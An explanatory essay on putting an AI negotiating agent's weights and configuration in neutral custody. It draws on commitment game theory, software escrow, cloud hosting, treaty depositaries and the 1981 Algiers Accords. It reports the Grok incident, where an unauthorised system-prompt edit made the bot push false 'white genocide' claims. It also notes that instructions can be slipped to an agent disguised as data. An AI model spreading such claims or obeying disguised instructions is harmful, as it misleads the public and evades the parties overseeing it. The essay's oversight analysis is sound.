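# Placing an AI agent's weights and configuration with a neutral custodian

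## Why anyone would hand an AI agent to a third party

An AI agent here is a program, built around a trained model, that negotiates, trades or makes other decisions for somebody. Its user can place it in custody by giving its files, or control over them, to a third party that the other side of a deal also trusts. Custody would assure the other side that nobody will secretly alter the agent after they begin to rely on it. The idea draws on software escrow, the bodies that keep treaties, and cryptographic keys split among several holders.

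The *principal* is the person, firm or state the agent acts for, and the agent is the *delegate*. The *counterparty* is the other side, which wants assurance that nobody has secretly changed the delegate. The *custodian* is the third party that holds the delegate, runs it, or controls changes to it.

A delegate's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how its model turns inputs into outputs. Its *configuration* is everything else that shapes its conduct: the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before any exchange), the tools it can call, its memory, the sampling settings that control how random its answers are, and the surrounding code. The *deposit* is the full set of files and settings that a principal hands to a custodian. A principal can rewrite a system prompt in seconds, and a counterparty who sees only the delegate's messages gets no direct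 sign of the change. *Quiet retuning* is any change to the weights or configuration that the principal makes without the counterparty's knowledge.

The usual worry about delegation is whether the principal can trust the delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as the allocation of tasks together with authority, responsibility and some means of establishing trust between the parties. The paper also predicts economies of agents that act for different users and organisations, with objectives that others may not know. In such an economy, an agent's counterparty must also decide whether to trust it, and economists have studied a version of this problem for decades.

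### A delegate as a commitment

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises. Appointing a delegate is one way to solve this problem. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) traces to Thomas Schelling (1960) the idea that people can commit themselves by signing a binding, public contract with a third party. A player who turns the game over to an agent with irreversible instructions to play strategy X has, in effect, already played X.

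In a simple example, two firms sell the same product. The margin (price minus unit cost) is 12 minus their total output, and each firm earns its output times the margin. A firm that expects its rival to produce *r* earns the most by producing (12 − *r*)/2. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's only when both produce 4. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose one firm, the principal, gives its output decision to a delegate that will produce 6 whatever happens, and the rival can see this. The rival's best reply is to produce 3. The margin falls to 3, so the principal earns 18 and the rival earns 9. Commitment raises the principal's profit by 2, entirely because the rival reacts to it. If the rival's output were fixed at 3, producing 6 would not be the principal's best reply.

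Once the rival has settled at 3, the principal does best by quietly retuning its agent to produce 4.5, which earns 20.25. Retuning therefore adds 2.25, slightly more than the commitment itself added. A rival who suspects this will not stay at 3. It would produce 3.75 against 4.5, the principal would respond with 4.125, and further responses would converge on 4 each, where the firms started.

| Situation | Delegate's output | Rival's output | Principal earns | Rival earns |
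|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Delegate visibly fixed at 6 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Delegate secretly retuned, rival still trusting | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
| Delegate really fixed at 6, rival not convinced | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

In the last row, a principal who has fixed the delegate but cannot prove it earns 12, 4 less than with no delegate. If the rival puts probability *p* on the lock being real and assumes that a principal who can retune the delegate will do so, the rival's best output is 12/(3 + *p*). The principal then earns more than the 16 it would get without a delegate only if *p* exceeds 0.6; at 0.9 it earns about 17.5. On these numbers, a custodian offers a service worth paying for once it can raise the rival's confidence well above 60%.

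The economists who developed the idea were thinking of human managers. John Vickers published an early model in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987) worked out a two-stage version in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*. Owners first choose pay contracts that reward a weighted mix of profit and sales, and the managers then choose outputs, each knowing the other's contract. Rewarding sales makes a manager treat production as cheaper than it is. In the two-firm example, pay that makes each unit seem 3 cheaper would lead a manager to choose an output of 6 without being told to, if the rival firm's manager maximises profit.

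This is nearer to an AI delegate than a dial stuck at 6. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners do not yet know demand or costs when they write the contract, so each owner wants a manager who will react to conditions as they turn out. What the owner fixes is a disposition, and the output follows from it. They also find that commitment is no free gift. If both owners in the example delegate in this way, each firm produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, well short of 16. (When firms compete on price instead, owners pay managers to hold sales down, and prices rise.)

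All of this depends on the managers knowing each other's incentives. Fershtman and Judd defend that assumption by arguing that contracts are "infrequently altered" and that repeated play would eventually reveal the managers' true incentives. They add that each owner will want its own manager's incentives to be common knowledge. A pay contract that stays in force for years fits that description fairly well, but a system prompt does not, so an AI delegate needs something else to keep its incentives fixed.

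### When the counterparty cannot see the instructions

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot observe can still commit anyone. He found that it cannot in Nash equilibria, where no player gains by changing only its own strategy, under two conditions: everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and the two have the same preferences over income and effort. In the example, if the rival cannot see the delegate's setting, its output cannot respond to that setting, so the principal loses nothing by choosing the best reply to the rival's output. The rival knows this, and both end at 4.

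Katz thought his conditions would typically not hold in practice. When they don't, clauses that a principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent to a course of action. This seems less likely with an AI agent. It draws no wage and needs no insurance, so its principal has little reason to write such clauses.

Koçkesen and Ok found a wider exception to the result. Often the other side can see that a delegate has been hired, even if it can't see the contract. In their bargaining example, a proposer makes either a low offer (5 for the proposer, 1 for the responder) or a high one (1 and 5), and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept the low offer, because 1 beats 0. But the responder can also pay for a delegate whose contract rewards it for refusing the low offer and accepting the high one. The proposer sees the delegate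 and reasons that nobody would pay for one just to accept 1, so the proposer makes the high offer without having read the contract. Under certain restrictions on what players believe after an unexpected move, Koçkesen and Ok extend this to a large class of sequential games.

Their argument holds only if hiring a delegate is a deliberate and somewhat costly act and the contract can't be renegotiated once play has begun. AI delegates meet neither condition well. A firm may deploy one just to save on staff, so other parties can't infer anything about its instructions from its presence, and the principal can revise those instructions between messages.

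Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation of the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose the rival reads the delegate's setting correctly 99 times in 100. If the rival is certain that the principal has chosen 6, it will treat a reading of 4 as an error and still produce 3. The principal can then drop to 4.5 without changing the rival's output. The rival therefore can't remain certain of 6, and the only equilibrium without randomisation is the original one, in which both produce 4.

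Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomisation. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, that is close to full commitment when the noise is small. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reached a related conclusion for games with many players: except for special payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game is the limit of outcomes of the noisy game as the noise shrinks.

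*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives explicit probabilities for a game with two choices on each side. If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader makes the commitment with probability 1 − ε. The follower always gives way after a signal of commitment. After the opposite signal, an alarm, it still gives way with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), which is a little under a half when ε is 1%. Because the leader cheats exactly as often as the signal errs, half of all alarms are false. The commitment is still tolerably reliable, but whoever has to act on an alarm is in a rather uncomfortable position.

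They then tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level. Each student played five rounds, with a new opponent every time. Leaders hid their choice in an envelope, and a draw from an urn of 100 chips decided whether the signal on the outside would be true. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose to commit in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. So the 10% group began roughly as Bagwell's argument predicts, but moved away from that prediction with experience.

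The experiment is good evidence that honest, imperfect inspection can support a commitment, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the principal might secretly retune the agent. The urn's errors were random, and everyone knew their rate. A principal who intends to retune the agent has a strong reason to corrupt the reading, and the counterparty cannot know how often that works. The counterparty therefore needs evidence from a source the principal does not control.

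Cost is another obstacle. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even a small amount to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it could see nothing, at least among fully rational players. The logic resembles Bagwell's. A rival who is sure of finding 6 will not pay to look, and a principal whom nobody checks will not stay at 6. Mixed strategies help here as well. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower in a contest buy a more or less precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that keeps the full value of commitment. Still, inspecting a large model is expensive, and a custodian who checks once and reports to every counterparty could reduce each one's cost of looking to almost zero.

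### Program equilibrium and mediators

Game theorists have also studied settings in which observation is built into the rules. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a computer program instead of an action, and each program can base its action on the text of the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe the broader family of program games, where the submitted programs, or delegates, can inspect or simulate each other beforehand to verify that the others will behave as agreed. In mediated equilibrium, from a 2009 paper by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz, players may instead hand their right to play to a mediator, which then acts for them according to a rule that everyone knows in advance.

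Either device would take the two firms further than one-sided commitment does. Let each submit the program "produce 3 if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise produce 4". Both programs match, total output is 6, the margin is 6, and each firm earns 18. A firm that submits anything else faces an output of 4 and can earn at most 16, so neither wants to deviate. A mediator gets the same result by producing 3 for each firm if both sign up, and 4 for a firm that signs up alone. (Their customers would call this a cartel. The mechanism is indifferent to whether the cooperation it supports is desirable.)

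Both constructions assume a computer or mediator that runs exactly what the players submitted. Without one, a firm has the same incentive to cheat as before. If its rival produces 3, it can show one program but run another that produces 4.5, and earn 20.25. Dafoe and colleagues list mediation among the ways of committing by delegation to "a trusted third party". The custodian serves as that third party for AI delegates.

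### Three forms of custody

In the lightest form of custody, the custodian stores a reference copy and publishes its *fingerprint*, a short cryptographic hash that changes if any bit of a file changes. If the parties have agreed when, and to whom, the custodian may release the copy, the arrangement is an *escrow*. A stored copy can settle a later dispute about what the principal promised to run. It does not stop the principal from running something else, so deterring that requires inspection and penalties. In the two-firm example, the expected penalty must exceed the 2.25 the principal gains by retuning. If checks catch one case in ten, the penalty must be above 22.5, which is more than the principal's total earnings from the honest arrangement.

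Under *neutral hosting*, the custodian runs the live copy as well as storing it. If the custodian is honest, this ensures that the delegate that acts is the one the parties agreed on. However, it also exposes the principal, because whoever runs a negotiator can probably read its instructions, including the worst terms it may accept, and has the technical means to retune it.

A custodian can also hold only the power to approve changes. The principal keeps the files and runs the delegate on its own machines, but no new version takes effect without the custodian's signature. Something on the principal's premises must then enforce this rule and report on it. The usual candidate is a processor that loads only signed software and provides *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of which software it has loaded. The custodian may need to see little more than cryptographic fingerprints of the files,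 but the counterparty has to put more of its trust in the chip and its maker.

### Four views and the questions that divide them

People who accept the case for commitment can still disagree about who should hold the delegate. Some think commercial escrow is enough, with a private firm holding or hosting the deposit under contract and courts dealing with breaches. Others think the larger cases, especially those in which states are the principals, need a public or international *depositary*, a body charged with keeping an instrument or asset impartially for several parties. A third group would trust no single holder and prefers *threshold custody*, in which at least *k* of *n* holders must act together to unlock or change the deposit. Still others would leave the agent with its principal, because they think the commitment is worth less than the control and secrecy the principal gives up, or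 that binding an agent is itself dangerous.

Supporters of commercial, public and divided custody disagree in large part about whether a custodian can stay neutral. A custodian is *captured* when it serves one side, its host government or itself while appearing neutral. People who think contracts and reputation prevent capture have little reason to pay for an international body, while those who think any single institution will eventually be captured will want several.

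With any kind of custodian, keeping an agent's files fixed may not keep its behavior fixed. A delegate set to produce 6 always produces 6, but one built on a language model responds to what it reads. Its behavior may change with its inputs even when its files stay the same, so a principal who cannot alter the deposited files may still be able to steer the agent. If this is common, custody protects the files but not the behavior that matters, and the case for not depositing the agent is much stronger.

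Agents need corrections, security patches and new instructions as circumstances change, and the principal and counterparty may both want to renegotiate. Any channel that allows legitimate updates can also be used to retune the agent quietly, but an agent that nobody can update will keep producing 6 long after the market has changed.

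## Commercial escrow and hosting under contract

Private companies already do much of what a neutral custodian would do. Escrow agents hold software that one firm owns and another relies on, and some now accept model weights and prompts. Cloud companies run models for customers who never see the weights. If these services are good enough, neutral custody needs a new kind of contract but not a new institution.

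Commercial escrow has much in its favor. Most deals that an AI agent might negotiate are ordinary business, and the parties want a custodian soon, at a price in proportion to the deal. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from one escrow agent, puts the yearly fee for a deposit at £1,400 to £1,850. An escrow agent caught tampering with one client's deposit would risk losing all its other clients, and Escode's *Software Escrow Verification* claims more than 14,000 client businesses. If a party cheats, courts and arbitrators know how to award damages. The parties can also tolerate some doubt about the custodian's honesty. In the two-firm example, commitment was worthwhile once the rival put the chance that the lock was real above 60%, and a reputable company with a signed contract might well meet that threshold.

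### How software escrow works

A business that licenses software usually receives only the compiled program, which it can run but cannot easily repair or extend. This becomes a problem if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Weigl, Binder and colleagues describe the standard remedy in *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*. The supplier gives an escrow agent the source code, the human-readable text from which programmers build the program. The agent must hand it to the business if an event named in their contract occurs.

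Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) covers software that the supplier hosts and the customer uses over the internet.

1. The supplier, the customer and the agent sign one agreement, which sits beside the customer's licence.
2. Within 20 business days the supplier uploads a complete copy of the source code, system images, scripts and documentation, with the passwords and the names of the people who know how the product works. Each new release calls for a new deposit.
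3. The agent tests the deposit, to whatever depth one of the parties has ordered.
4. The agreement lists the events that justify release. They include insolvency, the end of trading, a failure to support the software that the supplier does not cure within 10 business days of a warning, and a sale of the rights to a company that won't offer similar protection.
5. To obtain release, an officer of the customer sends a sworn or notarised declaration that such an event has happened. The supplier has 10 business days to deny it. If it stays silent, the agent hands over the deposit within the next 10. If it objects, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator rules.

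The escrow agent decides very little. It has no duty to check the facts in a certificate, and the arbitrator decides only whether one of the listed events occurred, based on documents alone. This keeps escrow cheap, and it makes neutrality fairly easy because the escrow agent has few chances to favor one side. A delegate's custodian would have more to do, but its main decision, whether the files in use match the deposit, is also nearly mechanical.

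### Checking the deposit

An untested deposit may be unusable, so escrow agents sell tests at several levels. The cheapest is an inventory, in which the agent confirms that the files are present, readable and free of viruses. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists a slightly deeper review for $1,095, in which an engineer also reads the documentation and looks for missing third-party components.

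A test build turns the source code into a working program. Escode's *Standard Build Verification* describes a service in which the supplier does this in its own environment while Escode's consultants watch and take notes. Escode's *Independent Build Verification* describes a full rebuild, which the escrow agent does alone in a newly created environment. Escode's guide prices technical verification at £1,500 to more than £15,000.

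Companies that sell escrow verification report that deposits are often poor. Iron Mountain's 2009 press release, *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification*, reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed more input from programmers. Its undated *Escrow Verification Services FAQ* puts the incomplete share at over 76%, repeats the 92% figure, and adds that 38% of verified deposits lack configuration or build instructions. Iron Mountain had a commercial interest in these figures because it sold verification, and the deposits that customers pay to test may not be typical. No independent count seems to be available. Weigl and colleagues discuss an earlier critic's complaint that escrowed material is often unusable after release, so the problem is probably real, even if its size is unknown.

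An incomplete deposit should be less of a problem for a delegate's custodian. A custodian who runs the delegate from the deposit will usually notice a missing part quickly, because the delegate will fail or behave oddly without it.

Where the test takes place matters more. A customer who fears the supplier's bankruptcy can accept a build on the supplier's own machines, since the supplier has little reason to fake it, but a counterparty who fears that the principal will quietly retune the agent can't accept a test on machines the principal controls. The most useful check for the counterparty is the one Weigl and colleagues automate, in which the escrow agent builds the program from the deposited source and compares the result with the program the customer received. Weights don't need compiling, so the custodian can simply compare a fingerprint of the deposited weights with one it takes from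 the copy in use.

### What has to be turned round

Ordinary escrow protects a customer whose supplier disappears. In a negotiation with an AI agent, the counterparty worries instead about a principal who is solvent, attentive and still able to edit the agent's files. It has no wish to take over the agent itself.

So the depositor becomes the party being restrained. In ordinary escrow, a supplier may change its software whenever it likes, as long as it deposits the new version. Several escrow agents automate this with a daily sync. If a principal retuned its AI delegate on Monday night, an escrow agent on these terms would file the retuned copy on Tuesday, and nobody would be in breach. If the escrow agent also kept Sunday's copy, it would have good evidence of the change, but the counterparty would have no reason to ask for it.

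The custodian's copy must also be the one in use. An idle copy is enough for a customer who needs it only after a disaster, but it would not stop a principal from running different weights or a different configuration.

Release of the files is the hardest part of commercial escrow to carry over, because a counterparty who received the delegate could read the worst terms it would accept in the system prompt. If those terms weren't written down, the counterparty could run the copy a thousand times with different offers to see which it accepted. Release would therefore give the counterparty a reason to allege a breach. A custody contract needs other remedies, such as a warning, a suspension or a payment, and the files should go to nobody except perhaps an arbitrator.

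### What belongs in the deposit

An incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illustrates why depositing the weights alone would do little. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports xAI's explanation that on 14 May someone without authorisation modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI mentioned no change to the weights. If its account is complete, a fingerprint of the weights would have been the same before and after the incident.

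It was not the first such change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved prompt edit that had briefly led Grok to censor sources discussing misinformation from Musk and Donald Trump. On xAI's account, both changes went against the company's own wishes. This gives a principal a selfish reason to want custody, because a custodian who must approve every change can block edits by a rogue employee as well as those the principal might make in bad faith.

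After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for code. Readers can see what xAI presents as the prompt, but they can't confirm from the site that the live bot uses it. Publication also did not keep a harmful instruction out. NPR reported that in July xAI had to remove another directive after Grok produced more toxic content.

Escrow firms make the same point about completeness in their advertising. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* states, "Recover the code alone, and you get a different AI." The firm's longer explainer, *What is AI escrow?*, divides a deposit into models, deployment settings, prompts and agent definitions, and the workflows that connect them to other systems. Escode adds hardware requirements and access keys. The table adapts these lists to a negotiating delegate.

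| Part of the deposit | What a principal could do if it stayed outside |
|---|---|
| Weights, with any fine-tuned additions | Swap in a differently trained model |
| System prompt and prompt templates | Change the goal or the walk-away price in one line |
| Tools and their permissions | Add a tool that asks the principal before every offer |
| Memory and reference documents | Plant a false market price, or a note about this counterparty |
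| Sampling settings | Make the delegate more erratic, or more predictable |
| Surrounding code and routing rules | Rewrite messages on their way out, or send some of them to another model |
| Versions of the running software and type of hardware | Alter some answers through small numerical differences |
| Passwords and access keys | Keep a way into the running system |
| Test questions with recorded answers | Dispute whether the installed delegate behaves as it did at deposit |

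Escode's list also includes the structure of the training data and the training settings, which a customer needs to retrain an AI system after its supplier has gone. The principal can reasonably withhold these from a custodian who doesn't need them because it only has to keep the delegate as it is.

The weights may be the hardest part to obtain. Codekeeper's explainer lists foundation models, the large general models on which others build, among the things a client can deposit. But its offer page excludes the weights of a model that the client uses through a provider. The client can deposit only what it has built around the model and any fine-tuned versions it has the right to deposit. Ordinary software escrow also has this problem. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* gives the example of a word processor whose deposit is incomplete because its spell checker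 comes from another company. If a delegate is built on a closed model, the deposit lacks most of the delegate. Its principal must use a model with downloadable weights, persuade the developer to join the contract, or find a host that already holds the weights.

### What AI escrow firms sell

Codekeeper's basic plan costs $599 a month for one AI application, plus $499 to set up each agreement. The client's systems sync to the vault every day, files can't be edited once stored, and Codekeeper checks for missing files every month. A $1,019 plan also includes up to four test rebuilds a year. For $1,799 and up, Codekeeper will keep an AI system's hosting paid for and running for an agreed period after the provider fails, while the customer recovers the system.

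Write-once storage would suit the reference copy of a delegate very well. The monthly check would be less useful to a counterparty, because it covers only the contents of the vault, not whether the live system matches them.

The triggers for release are more promising. In its explainer, Codekeeper suggests that customers negotiate triggers beyond insolvency and breach, including steep price rises, a lasting fall in performance below agreed benchmarks, and the unilateral replacement of a model without adequate time to adjust. The last trigger gives an unwanted change to a model legal consequences, which is what a counterparty wants, but the consequence is still that the customer receives the files. Codekeeper advertises a way to recover from a supplier's failure, but it lets the parties write their own conditions, so a firm like this could probably offer custody if clients asked for it.

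### Hosting that hides each side's secrets

Cloud companies have gone further than escrow agents by running models in production while shielding the model's developer and its user from each other. Shaurya Kethireddy described one such arrangement in *Slack AI: The Path to Multi-Cloud*, a May 2026 post for Slack, the workplace-messaging company. From 2023, Slack ran language models on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in an "escrow VPC" (virtual private cloud), a walled-off part of the cloud company's network. This kept Slack's data private to Slack and prevented Slack from accessing the developer's weights. In an earlier post, *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private* (2024), Slack called AWS the "trusted broker" between the two.

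Slack handled operations itself, including capacity, scaling and routing requests across regions. But it could deploy a model version only after that version reached the platform, and new models often arrived there weeks or months later than on Bedrock, Amazon's managed service for running models from several developers. The delay was one of Slack's reasons for moving to Bedrock in mid-2024.

On Bedrock, AWS does more of the work. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each developer has a "model deployment account" in every region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates and the developer cannot enter. The developer delivers a model, AWS makes a full copy of the software inside the account, and the copy serves customers from there. The developer therefore has no access to the customers' prompts or the model's answers. (AWS's documentation once called these "escrow accounts", to judge from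 a passage that a user quotes on its question forum, in *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*.)

This is the closest commercial arrangement to custody of a model. Once AWS has made its copy, the developer can send a new version but can't alter the one that is running. AWS controls what happens inside the account, and the customer chooses which of the available models to call.

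However, the arrangement restrains the wrong party. A principal who builds a delegate on Bedrock is AWS's customer, and nothing in the arrangement stops a customer from rewriting the system prompt or switching models. Slack's software switches models automatically when the first one slows down or performs badly, and users get their results "without ever knowing a complex failover had occurred behind the scenes". This is convenient for people who want a summary of their messages, but for a counterparty it would mean that the agent had been changed without notice. To serve as custody, the locked account would have to hold the configuration as well as the weights.

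Slack's history also suggests how much customers dislike being tied to one version. Slack first bought reserved capacity on Bedrock, with commitments of one to six months, and often had to wait for a commitment to expire before switching to a better model. It later moved much of its work to capacity without commitments so it could switch within a day. A principal in custody would pay for the kind of delay that Slack worked to remove.

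The secrecy has exceptions too. Some Bedrock models are available only to customers who let AWS share their prompts and answers with the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS may also store or review prompts and answers in limited circumstances, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The parties to a custody contract would need to rule out these exceptions, or at least know about them.

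MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on previously unused safety questions. Google wanted to keep the weights secret, and AVERI wanted to protect its questions. Both approved the code in advance, with hardware attestation to identify it, before the encrypted weights and questions entered a secure enclave, a sealed area of computing hardware that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The enclave was Google's, so AVERI had to trust the hardware's isolation. The trial was a single evaluation rather than months of bargaining, but private organisations supplied most of the technical components that neutral hosting needs.

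### A custody contract, clause by clause

Escode and Codekeeper do not offer a custody contract for a negotiating delegate, and Escrow London's template does not cover one either. Some companies may have signed such a contract privately. The sketch below adapts Escrow London's terms to this purpose.

1. Parties and term. The principal, the counterparty and the custodian all sign. If the weights belong to a model developer, the developer signs too. The custodian undertakes to keep the delegate as deposited until a fixed date or the end of a named negotiation.

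2. Deposit. The principal delivers every part in the table above before talks begin, and warrants that nothing else shapes the delegate's conduct. Escrow London's allowance of 20 business days after signature would be too slow for many negotiations. The custodian gives both sides a fingerprint of the whole deposit.

3. Verification. The custodian installs the delegate on machines that the principal does not control, puts the test questions to it and reports to both sides whether the answers match. Under Escrow London's terms, the tests carry no warranty that a deposit is accurate or complete. A delegate's custodian could keep most of that disclaimer, but would have to warrant that the running copy is the deposited one.

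4. Operation. The custodian runs that copy and no other, and keeps a log of every message. The principal may send the delegate only the kinds of information that the contract lists, such as market prices, because new instructions could otherwise arrive disguised as data.

5. Changes. Nobody alters the delegate without the written consent of both the principal and the counterparty, apart from narrow exceptions that the contract spells out. Escrow London's template already applies a similar rule to the agreement itself, which the parties can amend only if all three sign.

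6. Confidentiality. The custodian shows the counterparty neither the files nor the logs, and limits access to named members of staff. Escrow London may subcontract its duties to firms that accept the same confidentiality. For a delegate, whose prompt may be worth more than its code, the custodian should need both sides' consent.

7. Reports and breach. At agreed intervals the custodian sends both sides a signed statement that the running copy matches the fingerprint. If it doesn't match, the custodian suspends the delegate and tells both sides at once. If the principal caused the change, it owes an agreed sum, set high enough to deter retuning even though some changes may go undetected.

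8. Fees. Under Escrow London's terms the customer pays, and the agent may terminate if the bills go unpaid. In custody this would give the principal an easy way out: stop paying, collect the delegate and retune it. The parties should therefore pay for the full term in advance. Splitting the bill would also keep the custodian from depending on one side.

9. Conflicts of interest. Escrow London remains free to do other business with either party. A delegate's custodian should disclose such business and hold no stake in the outcome of the talks.

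10. Liability. Escrow London limits its total liability to one year's fees. At the rates Escode quotes, such a cap would come to less than £2,000, which is no comfort to a counterparty who has lost millions and little deterrent to a careless custodian. Larger promises are possible. NCC Group (2022), in terms for British public buyers, accepted some liability for losses that its own negligence caused, although those terms may cover services other than escrow. A custody contract could tie the cap to the value of the deal and require insurance, at the price of a much higher fee.

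11. Insolvency and exit. In ordinary escrow the supplier's insolvency opens the vault. Here the principal's insolvency should suspend the delegate, because a liquidator may now be giving the orders. The deposit still belongs to the principal, and bankruptcy law may let creditors claim it whatever the contract provides. Escrow London can resign for any reason on 60 days' notice. A delegate's custodian should stay until a successor named in advance has taken over, and the same successor should step in if the custodian itself fails. At the end of the term the custodian returns or destroys the deposit and tells the counterparty the date, so that nobody goes on relying on a commitment that has lapsed.

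12. Disputes and governing law. If both sides use all the time that Escrow London's terms allow, 50 business days can pass between the customer's declaration and the last papers reaching the arbitrator. A negotiation could be over by then, so the contract needs an emergency arbitrator who can inspect the files within days and without showing them to the counterparty. Escrow London's arbitrators sit in London, and English courts hear everything else. Two companies can usually live with an arrangement of this kind. A government is much less likely to let another country's courts rule on its negotiator, and a counterparty that won a judgment against it might struggle to collect.

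## Public depositaries and arms-control custody

A commercial custody contract relies on a court for enforcement, and courts are of little use when the principals are states. Governments have wide immunity from foreign courts, and no insurer could cover a breach that might start a war or cause a country to lose territory. A private custodian must also obey the law of the country it operates in, and in a dispute between large powers, that country may be one of the parties or an ally of one.

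Supporters of public custody want a body that both governments have accepted by treaty, that owes the same duty to each, and that local courts cannot give orders to. Such a body can also publicise a breach in ways a company cannot. Under the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's head, who passes the report to its Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it must tell every member state, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

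A sovereign state can still withdraw from any such arrangement, as IAEA members may do by written notice. Open withdrawal is a smaller problem than a secret change, which is what the counterparty mainly fears. In the two-firm example, the principal earns more by secretly retuning the delegate than by keeping its commitment. If it instead withdraws the delegate openly, the rival goes back to producing 4, and the principal's earnings fall from 18 to 16. So a custodian can be useful even if it can't force a state to keep its commitment, provided the state can't leave before the other side has had time to respond.

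### Keeping a treaty

Most treaties among many states already have a neutral custodian, the depositary. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) allows the negotiating states to appoint one or more states, an international organisation, or that organisation's chief officer as depositary. Article 76 describes the depositary's functions as "international in character" and requires it to perform them impartially, even when it disagrees with one of the states.

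The duties in Article 77 are mostly clerical. The depositary keeps the original text, prepares certified copies, receives signatures and notices, checks that they are in proper form, and tells the parties what has arrived. If a state objects to how the depositary does this, the depositary puts the question to the other states instead of settling it alone. To correct an error in the text under Article 79, the depositary notifies the states of the error and the proposed correction, and sets a time limit for objections. It passes any objection on to the other states. If there are none, it corrects the text, initials the change and sends the states a record.

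Rivals have trusted each other to act as treaty depositaries because the role involves so little judgment. The United States is the depositary of the IAEA's Statute, and the Soviet Union still joined the agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has three depositaries: the United States, Britain and Russia, which took over the role from the Soviet Union.

A custodian running an AI delegate has a much harder job than a depositary keeping a treaty. Every party to a treaty has a certified copy, so the parties would soon notice if the depositary altered the original. The text is usually public, so there is no secret to guard. The text also takes no action itself, and the depositary stays out of governments' arguments about what it means. A delegate needs electricity, repairs and engineers with access to its files. Its instructions are secret, so the counterparty can't keep a copy for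 comparison, and the delegate may act on them hundreds of times a day.

A treaty depositary could take on the lightest form of custody almost immediately. It would store a reference copy of the AI agent's weights and configuration, give each side the copy's fingerprint in place of a certified copy, and circulate a notice of every proposed change. Foreign ministries already have the staff for this. They would need engineers only if the depositary also had to check which agent was actually running.

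### The Algiers Accords

In January 1981 Iran and the United States used an escrow to end the hostage crisis. After the American embassy in Tehran was seized in November 1979, the United States froze $12 billion of Iranian assets, according to Fortune (2016). Iran held 52 hostages, and neither government would release what it held on the other's promise alone. Algeria acted as intermediary. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and its attached undertakings set out the exchange.

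1. Executive Order 12277, which the Office of the Federal Register publishes, compelled the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer Iranian assets to the Bank of England.
2. The Bank of England held them in the name of Algeria's central bank, the escrow agent.
3. Once the deposit reached $7.955 billion, including gold worth about $940 million, Algeria's central bank was to notify the governments. Iran then had to let the hostages leave immediately.
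4. Algeria's government certified to its central bank that all 52 had safely departed.
5. The central bank instructed the Bank of England to pay.

Of the $7.955 billion, $3.667 billion went to the New York Fed to repay loans from groups of banks that included American ones. Another $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputed sums. That left about $2.87 billion for Iran, which fits Fortune's report that $3 billion was returned.

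Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left, either side could end the deal on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice and the hostages left within that period, Iran would still be paid. Otherwise the assets would return to the United States. Neither government therefore had to rely on the other's goodwill or could back out just as the other carried out its side of the deal.

The division of labour is worth copying. The Bank of England held the assets, while Algeria decided when to release them. Iran could therefore accept a bank in a country allied to the United States, although it still had to trust Britain not to seize the deposit.

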